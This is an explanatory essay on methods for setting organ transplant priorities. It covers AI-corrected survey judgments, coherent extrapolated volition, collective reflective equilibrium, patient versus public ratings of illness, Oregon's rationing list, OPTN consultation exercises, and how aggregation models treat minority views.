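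Connie Rosati, who criticised full-information theories in 1995, also held that what is good for someone has to connect with what that person cares about, and worried that a person who knew everything might care about very different things. Her alternative standard asks about a person who is free of emotional distress and knows the available information. A review in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service suggests that theories requiring full information and theories requiring less of it are more alike than philosophers tend to think. For a kidney survey, an advantage of Rosati's more modest standard is that researchers can meet it. They can tell a calm respondent what doctors know about skin cancer, but not everything there is to know about every life.

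Under the more modest standard, respondents don't need every fact, so someone has to choose which facts they do need, and that person can steer the result. Respondents who are given a one-sided paragraph might complain, but if a designer changes the facts inside a predictive model instead, nobody reads them and can object.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg recognise a similar danger when researchers edit the list of features. They recommend staying neutral and open to criticism, and asking new participants whether they accept the edited list. Researchers could do the same with facts, by asking respondents what they would want to know and getting surgeons who disagree with one another to approve the answers. This would make it harder, but not impossible, to steer respondents.

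Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that what your fully informed self could reasonably want you to want depends on what that self could reliably convey to you. A designer could adopt a similar limit and correct only for facts that she could explain to the respondents. This would allow a correction based on a doctor's prognosis, but not one based only on an AI's prediction that people would change their minds after some experience nobody could describe to them.

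### Checking a prediction about people who do not exist

Researchers can test a model of raw judgments by hiding some of a respondent's choices and checking whether the model predicts them. Testing a model of informed judgments this way requires choices made by informed people. If the model predicts how learning a single fact would change people's choices, researchers can tell new respondents that fact and compare their choices with the prediction. But Artificial Improved Democracy predicts the choices of people who are informed, unconfused and unbiased all at once, and no such people are available to test the predictions against.

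Researchers also can't safely measure the effect of each correction separately and add the results together, because the facts that correct a person's ignorance can also confuse her. If a respondent uses three facts about each patient sensibly but gets confused when given nine, the extra facts have left her better informed but more confused. Researchers would then have to guess how she would use all nine facts if she weren't confused. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that their suggested experiments are "far from conclusive" and that they haven't tested them all, but they see no obstacle in principle.

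How much it matters that a prediction is unverified depends on how it is used. Their example is a transplant surgeon who has to choose a patient at 3 a.m. An AI trained on her own choices in hundreds of earlier cases would predict what she would choose without ignorance, confusion or bias. She can be more confident if the prediction matches her choice, and she has a reason to think again or ask a colleague if it doesn't, but she still makes the decision.

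An example with invented numbers shows why this is good advice. Suppose the surgeon's choice between two patients matches her own informed judgment 90% of the time, the AI's prediction also matches it 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so when they agree, they are right about 99% of the time. They disagree in the remaining 18% of cases, and the AI is wrong in exactly half of those. A disagreement therefore gives the surgeon good reason to think again, but no reason to follow the AI's recommendation.

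In practice the mistakes won't be fully independent. The AI learned from the surgeon's choices, so it will probably share some of her errors, and agreement should reassure her less than the 99% figure would justify. The bigger problem is that a kidney exchange algorithm doesn't review its predictions. If it acts on them automatically, nobody will notice the half of the disagreements in which it was wrong.

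Critics including Cave and colleagues also fear that people who depend on a moral AI will get worse at making moral judgments and will find its mistakes hard to detect. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call these dangers overblown and think the benefits outweigh them. They may be right about the decline in judgment when a surgeon makes her own choice before seeing the prediction. They are less convincing about detecting mistakes, since a mistake could go unnoticed in a prediction that nobody can check.

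### Overruling the answers people gave

When a patient loses out under an ordinary survey, the hospital can tell him that more people chose the other patient, and anyone can check this by counting the responses. Under Artificial Improved Democracy, the hospital might have to tell him that most people chose him but would have chosen the other patient if they had known more. To accept that explanation, he has to trust the researchers' model and their choice of facts.

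Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that basing policies on idealised views will be controversial. Their main defence is that they help people apply their own standards and don't impose standards that people might reject. This answers the objection that the values come from outside, but not the objection that someone else is applying them. For example, a man may agree that nobody should drive drunk without agreeing that his neighbour can decide when he is drunk.

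The hospital could avoid much of this problem by going back to its respondents. It could tell a respondent that she chose Patient B, that she had said years of life should count, and that doctors expect C to live just as long, and then ask whether she wants to change her answer. If she does, the hospital has her actual informed judgment and doesn't need a prediction. This costs more than running a model, and it informs only the sample, so everyone else might still object to the result. But it doesn't overrule the people the hospital surveyed. It would also show how often the predictions were right.

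There is a little evidence on how people feel about letting an AI work out better values than the ones they have. Shortly before ChatGPT came out in 2022, researchers asked 1,000 Americans how a company should choose the instructions for a very capable AI. They described a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot employee, and for each asked either what the instructions should be or how much the respondent would trust an AI that followed them.

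| Where the AI's instructions would come from | Result |
|---|---|
| Whatever the company wants | Did very badly everywhere, especially on trust |
| The values of the people using the AI | Did well, except for the government adviser |
| What a wide range of people say they prefer | Counted as a form of reflection; the reflective options generally did better than the two above |
| What the AI believes its users would do if they had a very long time to think | Also a form of reflection, with the same general result |
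| Whatever the AI believes will have the best outcome for society, after considering many possibilities | Did best across the different kinds of AI |

The researchers took this as a sign that people may be open to AI systems that follow a process for finding better values. That reading is optimistic, because the most popular option doesn't mention anyone's considered values, and it is hard to object to "the best societal outcome" without knowing who defines "best". The survey also described the AI as extremely wise and very good at fulfilling the intent of its instructions, which removes the main reason to distrust it. Even the option closest to Artificial Improved Democracy, which refers to users who had a very long time to think, doesn't mention that the AI might overrule what respondents had said.

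Participants also had trouble understanding what kind of AI the researchers meant, and the researchers rewrote their descriptions until a fifth trial run suggested that the meaning was clear. The answers are themselves raw judgments, from people who had probably never used such a system. The survey suggests that Americans didn't reject the general idea of reflection, but a hospital couldn't use it to predict whether they would accept a kidney decision that most of them had voted against.

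### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a much more ambitious version of the same idea for an AI far more intelligent than people. He worried about what such an AI would do if programmers simply wrote down what they thought they wanted. According to a LessWrong encyclopedia entry of the same title, the AI would instead predict what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were the people we would like to be, and "had grown up farther together". It would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole and look for the desires that converge.

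Artificial Improved Democracy changes what people know and tries to remove confusion and bias. Coherent extrapolated volition also changes their intelligence, character and upbringing. This makes the resulting judgments even harder to check than informed ones, because researchers can test the effect of telling someone about skin cancer, but they can't produce a person who has grown up further together with the rest of humanity.

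It is also unclear what the AI should do if people's desires don't converge. Respondents who agree on every medical fact can still disagree about whether dependents should count, and more intelligence might not resolve the disagreement. Baum quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%. Following this suggestion would require a way to compare how strongly different people hold their views.

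Baum also argues that the designer has to choose how people's values should develop, including whether to imagine people thinking alone or in groups, for how long, and what to do with any contradictions that remain. Yudkowsky preferred groups because he expected them to make people nicer. Baum replies that groups suffer from groupthink and favour their own members, and that individuals working largely alone produced much of the most distinguished moral philosophy.

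More thinking may not improve people's values. Baum's example is the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded that having children is always wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum assumes that Benatar didn't want this before he studied the question, and thinks Benatar's earlier views were probably better. Someone who agrees with Benatar would say that Baum has assumed the answer. Either way, the example is a stronger objection to coherent extrapolated volition than to a hospital that corrects a few medical beliefs. Benatar reached his conclusion by following an argument about harm and benefit to an extreme, and learning a fact about skin cancer won't change a respondent's views that radically.

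### Testing public views against ethical theories

Collective reflective equilibrium deals with doubtful public views by testing them against ethical theories. The name comes from John Rawls's idea that people justify their moral beliefs by adjusting their judgments about cases and their general principles until they fit together. In Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane's version, the judgments come from surveys of the public and, where feasible, from citizens' juries. The table compares it with the other two proposals.

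| | Artificial Improved Democracy | Coherent extrapolated volition | Collective reflective equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | Choices in surveys | The desires of all humanity | Surveys and citizens' juries |
| Corrects for | Ignorance, confusion, bias | Limits of knowledge, intelligence, character and upbringing | Framing and prejudice, then conflict with most ethical theories |
| Final decision | A person whom the model advises | An AI | Policymakers, subject to the democratic process |

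Researchers first screen the public's views by checking that answers don't depend on the order or wording of the questions, that respondents understood the issue and had time to reflect, and that the sample represents the population. They also compare what people say with what they do. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane cite surveys in which fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, although over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so. Savulescu and colleagues would correct the stated views to match behaviour more closely. Skorburg and colleagues would do the opposite for religion in kidney surveys, correcting choices to match stated views more closely, so two careful teams could adjust the same data in opposite directions. The Down syndrome figures are weak evidence that women misjudge themselves, since women who would never end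 a pregnancy may be less likely to take the test.

Policymakers, ethicists and other deliberators then compare the screened views with ethical theories. They reject a view that conflicts with most reasonable theories, however popular it is, and give more weight to a view that several theories support. For self-driving cars, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane consider three theories. These are utilitarianism, which maximises well-being; a Kantian view on which everyone's equal dignity rules out trading people off against one another; and contractualism, which judges actions by what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. The public's preference for saving women over men conflicts with all three. Utilitarianism and contractualism support the public's preference for saving the greater number. In a separate survey, 107 of 109 people chose to save five lives rather than toss a coin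 between saving five and saving one.

*Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (Savulescu, 2025) considers an organ allocation case in which a hospital can save either a 35-year-old or a 50-year-old, and each would live another 20 years. A survey about ventilators found strong public support for saving younger people in such cases. Utilitarianism gives no reason to prefer either patient because the benefit is equal. The view that everyone deserves about 70 years before anyone gets more also treats them alike. But one could argue that the 35-year-old deserves priority because he has had less life so far. The public's view therefore has some theoretical support, which a survey alone could not show, but not enough to settle the matter.

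Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane also admit that they have no "ready recipe" for cases where some theories support a popular view and others reject it, and Savulescu writes that it isn't exactly clear when to revise the theory and when to revise the intuition. Counting the theories that support a view can also mislead, because theories that tend to reach the same answers don't provide independent evidence when they agree. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane cite a study in which people who didn't know which of the people affected they would be often chose as utilitarians would. Whoever picks the theories can also influence the result, as can whoever picks the facts.

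Researchers have begun to use the method. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* describes two surveys, one of experts and one of British citizens, that apply it to studies in which volunteers are deliberately infected. In June, Bauer (2026) advertised a job in a national programme in Singapore that is named after the method and includes AI among its subjects. Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu (2026), in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, argue that the method can give policies more legitimacy than a referendum because it involves examining people's reasons and filtering out bias. This is plausible if legitimacy depends partly on the quality of the reasons behind a policy, but people who think it depends on counting everyone's vote equally will object to the filtering.

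The method's main advantage over Artificial Improved Democracy is that people have to state publicly why they are setting a popular view aside. A hospital using it could exclude race and religion whatever its survey found, and could keep the rule that survey scores never reduce the number of transplants. The method would help less in deciding whether heavy drinkers should get lower priority. Utilitarians would consider only the consequences of that policy, while contractualists could also consider what each patient deserves. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane would give the public's views much more influence in cases of reasonable disagreement like this one, so the hospital would still need to know whether its respondents were right about how past drinking affects a new kidney.

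## Asking the people a decision affects

A hospital that doubts whether its respondents understand dialysis can teach them about it or use a model to correct their answers. It can also ask people on dialysis, who already know how they feel after a session and what they have had to give up.

This argument from knowledge is different from the all-affected principle, which gives patients a say because the decision changes their lives. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 82 papers that argued over whether patients or the general public should judge how bad it is to live with an illness. Many papers favoured the public because taxpayers fund health care. Helgesson and colleagues call that irrelevant, since paying for a treatment may give people a right to decide who gets it but doesn't teach them what the illness is like.

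The two arguments favour different respondents. A man who spent six years on dialysis before his transplant knows a great deal about it, but the hospital's next decision may not affect him. A woman who learned last month that her kidneys are failing knows much less, but she has a stronger claim to a say because she may die waiting. Researchers can also pass knowledge on. Thirty patients can describe life on dialysis for a thousand other respondents to read before they answer, but those respondents can't exercise the patients' right to a say for them.

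Respondents learn only part of what they need to know from experience. Patients don't learn the outlook for skin cancer in remission by living with kidney failure, and a patient who used to drink doesn't know whether other people's drinking harmed their transplants. Patients need a doctor to tell them these facts as much as anyone else does.

### How patients and the public rate the same illness

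Health economists have often compared how people with an illness and members of the public judge its severity. They commonly use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in poorer health as a fraction. NICE, which issues guidelines on health care in England and Wales, recommends basing the fraction on the judgments of members of the public who read a description of the illness. Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency prefers the judgments of people who have the illness.

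Patients usually value their own health more highly than the public does. In *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences*, people with chronic low back pain valued theirs 0.069 higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.063 to 0.076). That is more than twice 0.03, the researchers' estimate of the smallest difference that matters to such patients. They also cite a meta-analysis of 30 studies that found the same pattern across many illnesses. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* mentions an earlier, smaller meta-analysis that found no significant difference, so the gap may not appear everywhere.

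Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outsiders would expect such a life to be undesirable. Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, which the campaign group Not Dead Yet compiled, cites a figure of 86% for people with high-level quadriplegia who rated their quality of life as average or better. A campaign group has reason to pick favourable figures, and "average or better" is a lower bar than "good". Almost half of Albrecht and Devlieger's interviewees with moderate to serious disabilities gave a less favourable answer, so the result doesn't show that disability makes no difference to people's lives, but an outsider who assumed these people were miserable would have been wrong about most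 of them.

The difference between the public's and patients' valuations can decide who gets a kidney. Suppose the public values a year on dialysis at 0.5 and patients value it at 0.7, while both groups value a year with a transplant at 0.9. The first candidate will die almost at once without a kidney and live three years with one, gaining 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 QALYs. The second will live ten years either way, on dialysis or with a transplant. He gains 10 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 4 QALYs by the public's values, but 10 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 2 by the patients'. A hospital that wants the largest gain would give the kidney to the second candidate if it asked the public, and to the first if it asked patients.

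This example also shows why each side can claim that its method is better for patients. The public's low ratings make treatments that relieve an illness look more valuable, while patients' higher ratings do the same for treatments that keep people alive with it. Helgesson and colleagues reasonably dismiss both claims, because benefiting someone doesn't make a number any more likely to be accurate.

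### Why the ratings differ

Healthy people tend to underestimate how far patients adapt, as *Adaptation and illness severity* also argues. Patients adapt in very different ways, which Menzel and colleagues listed in a 2002 paper quoted by Helgesson and colleagues. A former cyclist who can no longer walk may take up wheelchair sports, and other people become better at using the abilities they still have. But patients may also lower their expectations or refuse to admit how bad things are. If patients rate their condition higher than the public does because of new skills and activities, they know something the public has missed, but higher ratings that come from denial hide a real loss.

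The public may also focus on what an illness takes away. A healthy person imagining dialysis may think of the needles and the lost afternoons, and forget that the patient still has friends, music and football. If this explanation is right, the patients' ratings are the better guide.

It is also possible that the two groups agree about the illness but use the scale differently. Someone who has been seriously ill may no longer mean the same thing by "7 out of 10". Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, in *It must be awful for them*, found that ratings depended partly on how the raters' own health compared with the condition they were rating. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspected that measurement methods caused most of the gap, and expected patients and healthy people to agree more under better methods.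 If so, it would be a mistake to infer that either group was ignorant. A kidney survey avoids much of this problem because respondents choose between two patients instead of giving numerical ratings.

Another effect would remain in pairwise comparisons. In a 2003 commentary that Helgesson and colleagues quote, Ubel and colleagues compare judging illnesses to judging how far apart two distant objects are. To a healthy person, being paralysed on one side of the body may seem about as bad as being paralysed and unable to speak, but to someone living with either condition, the ability to speak makes an enormous difference. Similarly, respondents with no experience of dialysis may see little difference between two years on it and eight, while patients see a strong reason to put one person ahead of the other.

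Helgesson and colleagues conclude that patients are the more accurate source overall, mainly because they are better informed, but they don't consider the question settled. They point out that the two sides make nearly the same objection, one saying that the public can't imagine illness and the other that patients have forgotten what full health is like. Both can be right, which suggests relying on patients' answers most when the question compares degrees of illness. For comparisons between illness and health, people who have had both dialysis and a successful transplant seem the best judges, though how people feel now tends to affect how they remember past health.

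### Oregon's ranked list

In the early 1990s Oregon tried to use other people's ratings of illness in its public health insurance. Medicaid, which the federal and state governments jointly run for people on low incomes, covered only Oregonians below half the poverty line. The state wanted to cover everyone below the poverty line, another 120,000 people according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). To pay for this, it would rank treatments and stop covering those at the bottom. The budget would determine the cutoff.

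According to *Who gets to live?*, the state's ranking drew on a telephone survey that asked 1,001 Oregonians about the quality of life of people with various conditions. The Oregon Health Services Commission's report (1991) also has appendices on treatment outcomes and public hearings, so the survey was not the only source. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery ranked first, followed by maternity care and then treatments that prevent death without full recovery. Treatments that hardly improve a patient's quality of life ranked last. Within each group, the order depended on outcomes, a scale of well-being and the planners' sense of what was reasonable.

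Oregon needed federal permission for the plan, but on 3 August 1992 Louis Sullivan, the US health secretary, refused it on the grounds that the plan would violate the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. According to a news release in the files of the Oregon Legislature (1992), the plan would have enlarged Medicaid while excluding care for some disabled or chronically sick people already in the program. Sullivan's example was the low priority given to liver transplants for people with alcoholic cirrhosis, a case similar to the heavy drinker in the kidney survey. The plan ranked these transplants low because it assumed that the patients' quality of life would be lower than that of people without an impairment.

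The department's lawyers also objected to the survey itself. They argued that it quantified stereotypes about disability, and that the ranking rested largely on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less. Some Oregonians suspected that the real reason was political, since President George Bush was about to face Bill Clinton, who favoured the plan, in an election. The state amended its proposal, and the Clinton administration approved it in March 1993. The Los Angeles Times article *Oregon Wins OK to Ration Medical Care* reported that the approved plan covered everything down to line 568 of the list and left out the 120 treatments below it.

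The argument continued for decades. The National Council on Disability, a federal advisory body, wrote in its *NCD Letter to Center for Medicaid and CHIP Services* (2022) that Oregon's health plan had recently confirmed it still used the QALY. Oregon has since passed two bills that advocates welcomed as a ban on using such measures to restrict care, according to Disability Rights Oregon's *Landmark Legislative Healthcare Wins for People with Disabilities*.

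Asking disabled people to rate their own lives would have dealt with the stereotypes, but not with the premise that saving a life counts for less when that life is rated lower. Suppose the public rates life in a wheelchair at 0.5 and wheelchair users rate it at 0.8. With the public's rating, saving a wheelchair user counts half as much as saving someone who will recover fully. With the wheelchair users' rating, it still counts only four fifths as much. Anyone who thinks saving each life should count equally needs a rule that leaves disability out of the calculation, however accurate the ratings are.

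### Who helped to set the weights for lungs and kidneys

Both patients and professionals took part in the 2020 exercise that helped American transplant officials set the weights in the new lung score (Alcorn, 2020, *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*). Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys*, reports who took part in a later exercise about kidneys from deceased donors.

| Group | Lungs, 2020 | Kidneys, 2022 |
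|---|---|---|
| Transplant hospital professionals | 44% | 65% |
| Patients, donors and their families | 31% | 10% |
| Staff of organizations that recover organs | 9% | 8% |
| Other transplant, medical or research professionals | 7% | 11% |
| Tissue-matching laboratory staff | 4% | 6% |
| General public and others | 5% | 1% |
| Number of participants | 196 | 431 |

Professionals were in the majority both times. Alcorn says that patients' 31% share of respondents is higher than usual for comments on transplant policy, and credits the organisers' efforts to reach them. But the patient group included few people who were waiting for lungs. OPTN (2020), the transplant network, counted 57 people in this group, of whom 67% were recipients or their relatives, 17% (about ten people) were candidates or their relatives, 8% were living donors and 8% (about five people) belonged to donor families. Many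 of the patients also lived near Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part.

Transplant recipients know what waiting for lungs is like, so they are good respondents if the aim is to survey informed people. But the old system worked for them, and patients who died waiting could not take part. One participant in the public consultation complained that the exercise had no input from "the true population of patients who are ill".

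The groups disagreed most clearly over how to weigh urgency (how soon a patient would die without a transplant) against the likelihood of survival after one. The existing lung score gave urgency 67% and survival 33%. Hospital professionals chose 56% and 44%, while the general public chose 36% and 64%, almost the reverse of existing policy. The general public group had only about ten people, so its result is weak evidence of what Americans as a whole think.

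Staff of the organisations that recover organs also stood out, ranking people who had previously donated an organ first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. Otherwise the groups' averages were fairly close, with most groups ranking children near the top. For many of the comparisons, Alcorn found plenty of variation within each group but little between the groups' averages. This matches the Israeli kidney surveys, where a member of the public was about as likely to disagree with another member of the public as with an expert.

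Some of the disagreement over survival may have come from a misunderstanding. The question was about survival for one year after a transplant, but several participants wrote that they cared about longer periods, and one said that a year was too short. Participants spent an average of eight minutes on the exercise. OPTN's staff considered informed participation more important than a large sample, but being involved in transplants did not guarantee that people understood what the score would measure.

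In the kidney exercise, participants gave the highest priority to patients who urgently needed a transplant because they could no longer have dialysis. They also ranked hard-to-match patients, previous donors and patients likely to live long with the kidney above someone who had waited 10 to 15 years. Larkin warns that the raw totals lean towards the views of hospital professionals and that the exercise "is not a public opinion survey". In OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update*, one critic argued that the exercise had assumed high-quality kidneys, when most come from medically complex donors and few centres or patients want the ones that are harder to place. A patient might well accept a long wait only for an excellent kidney.

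### Disabled people's judgments and a language model's

Researchers have begun to compare language models with people with relevant experience, especially in recognising ableist language, which treats disabled people as lesser. *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) reports that four models could recognise language related to autism but often missed that a passage was offensive. The models tended to react to particular words, while human annotators considered the context, who was speaking and what effect the words might have.

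Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, got a result more favourable to the models. They collected comments on ableist language from trained members of the disability community and from OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, then asked disabled participants to judge both sets. The participants agreed with both equally but significantly preferred the model's comments because they were consistent and easy to read. They also valued the emotional depth and cultural grounding of the human comments.

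The preference was partly for a style of writing, and the researchers only learned that the model's comments were acceptable by asking disabled people, so the result doesn't show that a model can stand in for disabled respondents. A developer who stopped asking them would have no way of noticing when a new model, or a new kind of insult, led to disagreement between the model and disabled people. Even a model that agreed with them perfectly could only replace them as a source of knowledge, because it couldn't give them a say in the decision.

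Disabled people in one country may also judge differently from disabled people in another. For *Disability Across Cultures* (2025), researchers asked 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India to rate toxic and ableist comments, and had language models rate them too. Instructing the models to consider the perspective of a disabled person in India hardly changed their outputs, perhaps because the task called mostly for numbers and short answers. So a developer can't assume that naming a community in an instruction produces that community's judgments.

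These studies used people's judgments to check models. The transplant exercises went further by asking people what a system's priorities should be. Most of the objections to consulting those affected apply to this kind of exercise.

### Self-interest

Patients stand to gain if their treatment looks more valuable, and *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* raises the possibility that they exaggerate how bad their health is for this reason. Helgesson and colleagues reply that patients usually rate their health higher than the public does, which makes treatments that would improve it look less worthwhile.

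That reply works for ratings of health but not for allocation, where respondents can simply vote for people like themselves. One participant in the kidney exercise wanted priority for hard-to-match patients and wrote, "I should know as I am one of those extremely biologically difficult patients". This person knows what years of failed searches for a donor are like, but would also benefit from the priority. A designer could separate the knowledge from the self-interest by asking such patients to describe a long search, and having them choose only between candidates whose situations differ from their own.

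Professionals have interests too. The staff who recover organs, whose job is to place them efficiently, gave efficient placement more weight than any other group did. One participant in the lung exercise argued that survival after a transplant had to count as long as the government judged transplant centres by their survival rates. If self-interest disqualified patients, it would also disqualify many of the people who usually set the rules. This is another reason to ask a mixture of groups and to publish each group's answers separately, as the transplant network did.

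### Getting used to bad conditions

Philosophers sometimes illustrate the danger of adaptation with a happy slave, who prefers slavery to freedom but still has an interest in being free. A patient who has stopped hoping for a normal life may likewise say that dialysis is fine. A hospital that believed him would give him lower priority for a kidney because he had adapted to his illness. Helgesson and colleagues quote the economist Paul Dolan and a co-author, who argue that it may be unjust for patients to lose out because their own effort to adapt has made treatment look less valuable.

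This objection is strongest when patients rate their own lives and a formula turns the ratings into priorities. It is weaker when they choose between two other patients, because someone who has adapted to dialysis can still see that eight years of it are worse than two. It also doesn't apply to every kind of adaptation. The cyclist who takes up a wheelchair sport has found something worth doing, and it would be condescending to discount her satisfaction. Researchers can tell the cases apart by asking, for example, what the patient can no longer do, whether he misses it, and what he would risk to get it back.

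### Conflict among those affected

The people a decision affects may want incompatible things. In Oregon, 120,000 people stood to gain insurance from a plan that would have taken some treatments away from disabled people who were already insured. A survey of those affected could have come out either way, depending on how many people from each group the state included. In the kidney exercise, some living donors wrote that they had given a kidney on the understanding that they would go to the front of the queue if they ever needed one. A hard-to-match patient asked what people like her were supposed to do without a donor.

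But a survey of the general public would make these conflicts harder to see without removing them, because the few donors and hard-to-match patients in it would have little effect on the average. The donors' comments also reveal that transplant programmes made them a promise, which an ordinary respondent couldn't be expected to know. Asking those affected brings out such claims, but a rule of aggregation is still needed to decide between them.

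### The burden on patients

The people whose answers are most valuable often have the least time and energy for surveys. Someone who can barely breathe, for example, may not want to spend an afternoon comparing attributes. Participants in the lung consultation also warned that the material was too difficult for many patients and asked for simpler language.

The burden is lighter if the hospital only needs to learn what patients know. A few dozen patients can give interviews once, at home or during dialysis, for proper pay, and later surveys can reuse their answers. Relatives and former patients can supply much of this knowledge. If the hospital wants to give patients a say, it has to reach people who are ill now, and it can't reuse the answers of people who have since died or recovered. Short questions help, and so do recruiters whom patients trust, like the committee member who recruited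 patients around Washington. But a sample that depends on one recruiter will overrepresent her region.

### Consultation without power

An organisation can ask patients for their views and then do what it had planned anyway. The lung exercise allows a rough check on this, because the committee in charge recorded its own priorities, studied the community's, and then recorded its own again. Before the second round, staff asked members to read the participants' comments and told them they might have to argue for a view they disagreed with. The table shows the percentage weights, with the six groups of participants counting equally in the community's column. OPTN (2021) published the committee's final results.

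| Attribute | Committee before | Community | Committee after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 27 | 18 | 29 |
| Survival after the transplant | 10 | 19 | 13 |
| Being a child | 26 | 22 | 31 |
| Being hard to match | 19 | 18 | 17 |
| Having donated an organ | 9 | 11 | 4 |
| Efficiency in placing the organ | 9 | 10 | 6 |

Alcorn's report gives the committee's first weight on hard-to-match patients as 10, but this is probably a misprint for 19. The printed weights add up to 91 rather than 100, and the report's statement that the committee gave 54% to considerations of fairness is correct only if this weight is 19.

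After studying the community's answers, the committee moved towards the community on survival after the transplant and away from it on urgency, children, previous donors and efficiency. The differences across all six attributes totalled 26 points before and 38 afterwards (or 33 and 38 with the printed figure of 10). On these numbers, reading what patients and others wanted did not bring the committee closer to them overall.

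However, one of the options the committee sent for computer modelling gave urgency and survival equal weight, as the community had, and another round of public comment was still to come. In *Why the new system for organ allocation is an improvement*, published by Pulmonary Fibrosis News, a patient with the disease who had taken part wrote that the results of patients' input were visible in the new system. One satisfied participant can't show how much influence patients had, but a process that leaves patients feeling heard has some value even when it doesn't follow their answers.

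A committee may also have good reasons to depart from a survey. The lung committee knew that some participants had not understood that the question was about one year of survival, and with only about ten people in the general public group, copying the averages would have been reckless. A committee that includes patients for their knowledge only has to take what they know into account, but if they are there because they have a right to a say, it must either give them a fixed share of the weights or explain publicly whenever it overrules them. Under a rule requiring explanations, the lung committee would have had to say why it cut its weight for previous donors from 9% to 4% after learning that the community wanted 11%.

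## What happens to minority views when answers are combined

The lung committee could see that it was overruling the community on previous donors, because the transplant network had reported each group's answers separately. When researchers instead fit one model to everyone's answers, they get one score per patient, and the scores don't show who disagreed or how strongly.

### Three kinds of minority

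People who give the less popular answer to a question are a minority of opinion. A social minority is a group with less power than others or a history of worse treatment, such as an ethnic or religious minority. It need not be small. Women are about half the population, but Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, want them to have a strong voice in decisions about abusive comments because harassers often target them. The people affected by a decision are a minority in a third sense, because they are usually few compared with the general public.

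The people who hold a minority opinion, the members of a social minority, and the people affected by a decision can be different groups. Suppose a hospital asks 1,000 people whether past heavy drinking should lower a patient's priority, and 700 say yes. The 300 who disagree are the minority of opinion. The region also has a small religious community that forbids alcohol, and most of its members side with the majority. The people affected are the patients who used to drink heavily. Some of them say no, but others blame themselves and say yes. Giving the religious community's answers extra weight would make things worse for the former drinkers, so a hospital that promises to "protect minorities" needs to specify which minority it means.

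### How a single model hides a split

The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as noise, so its scores don't distinguish people who waver from people split into firm camps. Suppose two towns are choosing between Patients B and C. In the first, each person picks B 60% of the time. In the second, 60% of people always pick B and 40% always pick C. The model produces the same scores for both towns, but in the second the same people lose every time the choice comes up, while in the first no particular group holds the losing view.

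Researchers could tell the towns apart by asking everyone the same question twice. In the first town, two answers from the same person would match 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, and in the second they would always match. In Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study, repeat answers to controversial pairs matched about 80% of the time. That is closer to the second town's rate, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from people with different views.

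A survey that asks each question once can still reveal groups with different views if researchers record which answers came from the same person, because someone who ignores age in one choice will probably ignore it in the next. The original kidney model pooled all the answers and lost that information.

Developers of classifiers, which sort items into categories, often make the same mistake. For example, they pay several people to say whether an online comment is toxic, then train the classifier on the majority's answer. Gordon and colleagues report that a toxicity classifier's performance falls from 0.95 to 0.73 when the evaluation also counts the people who disagreed with the majority. On this common measure of accuracy, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

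### Averaging people's weights

Another approach is to model each person separately, then combine the models. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) did this with 18 million answers that 1.3 million people gave on the Moral Machine website. The method estimates how much weight each person gives to each feature of a crash, then averages the weights.

Even if everyone answers honestly, a minority can lose more often than its size would suggest. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, showed this for two groups whose members all agree with one another. Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow, and the wider the angle between the arrows, the more cases the groups disagree about. If the angle is *φ* and the minority's share of the population is *α*, the average points away from the majority's arrow by an angle *ψ*, where

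tan *ψ* = *α* sin *φ* / (1 − *α* + *α* cos *φ*)

The minority gets its way in *ψ*/*φ* of the disputed cases, which gives these results:

| Cases on which the groups agree | Disputes won by a 30% minority | Disputes won by a 5% minority |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 28% | 4.2% |
| Half | 26% | 3.3% |
| One third | 21% | 2.2% |
| One sixth | 13% | 1.1% |

The minority wins a smaller share of cases as the disagreement grows, so averaging protects it least when the stakes for it are highest. The exact figures depend on each group being united and on cases varying equally in every direction, and neither is true of real patients.

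People may also answer dishonestly. Feffer and colleagues prove that whatever weights the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate its own so that the average matches what it really wants. If the groups reach a point where neither would gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. Such exaggeration is unlikely in a one-off online survey, where respondents don't know what others will say. It is more likely when a transplant network repeatedly consults the same hospitals and patient groups.

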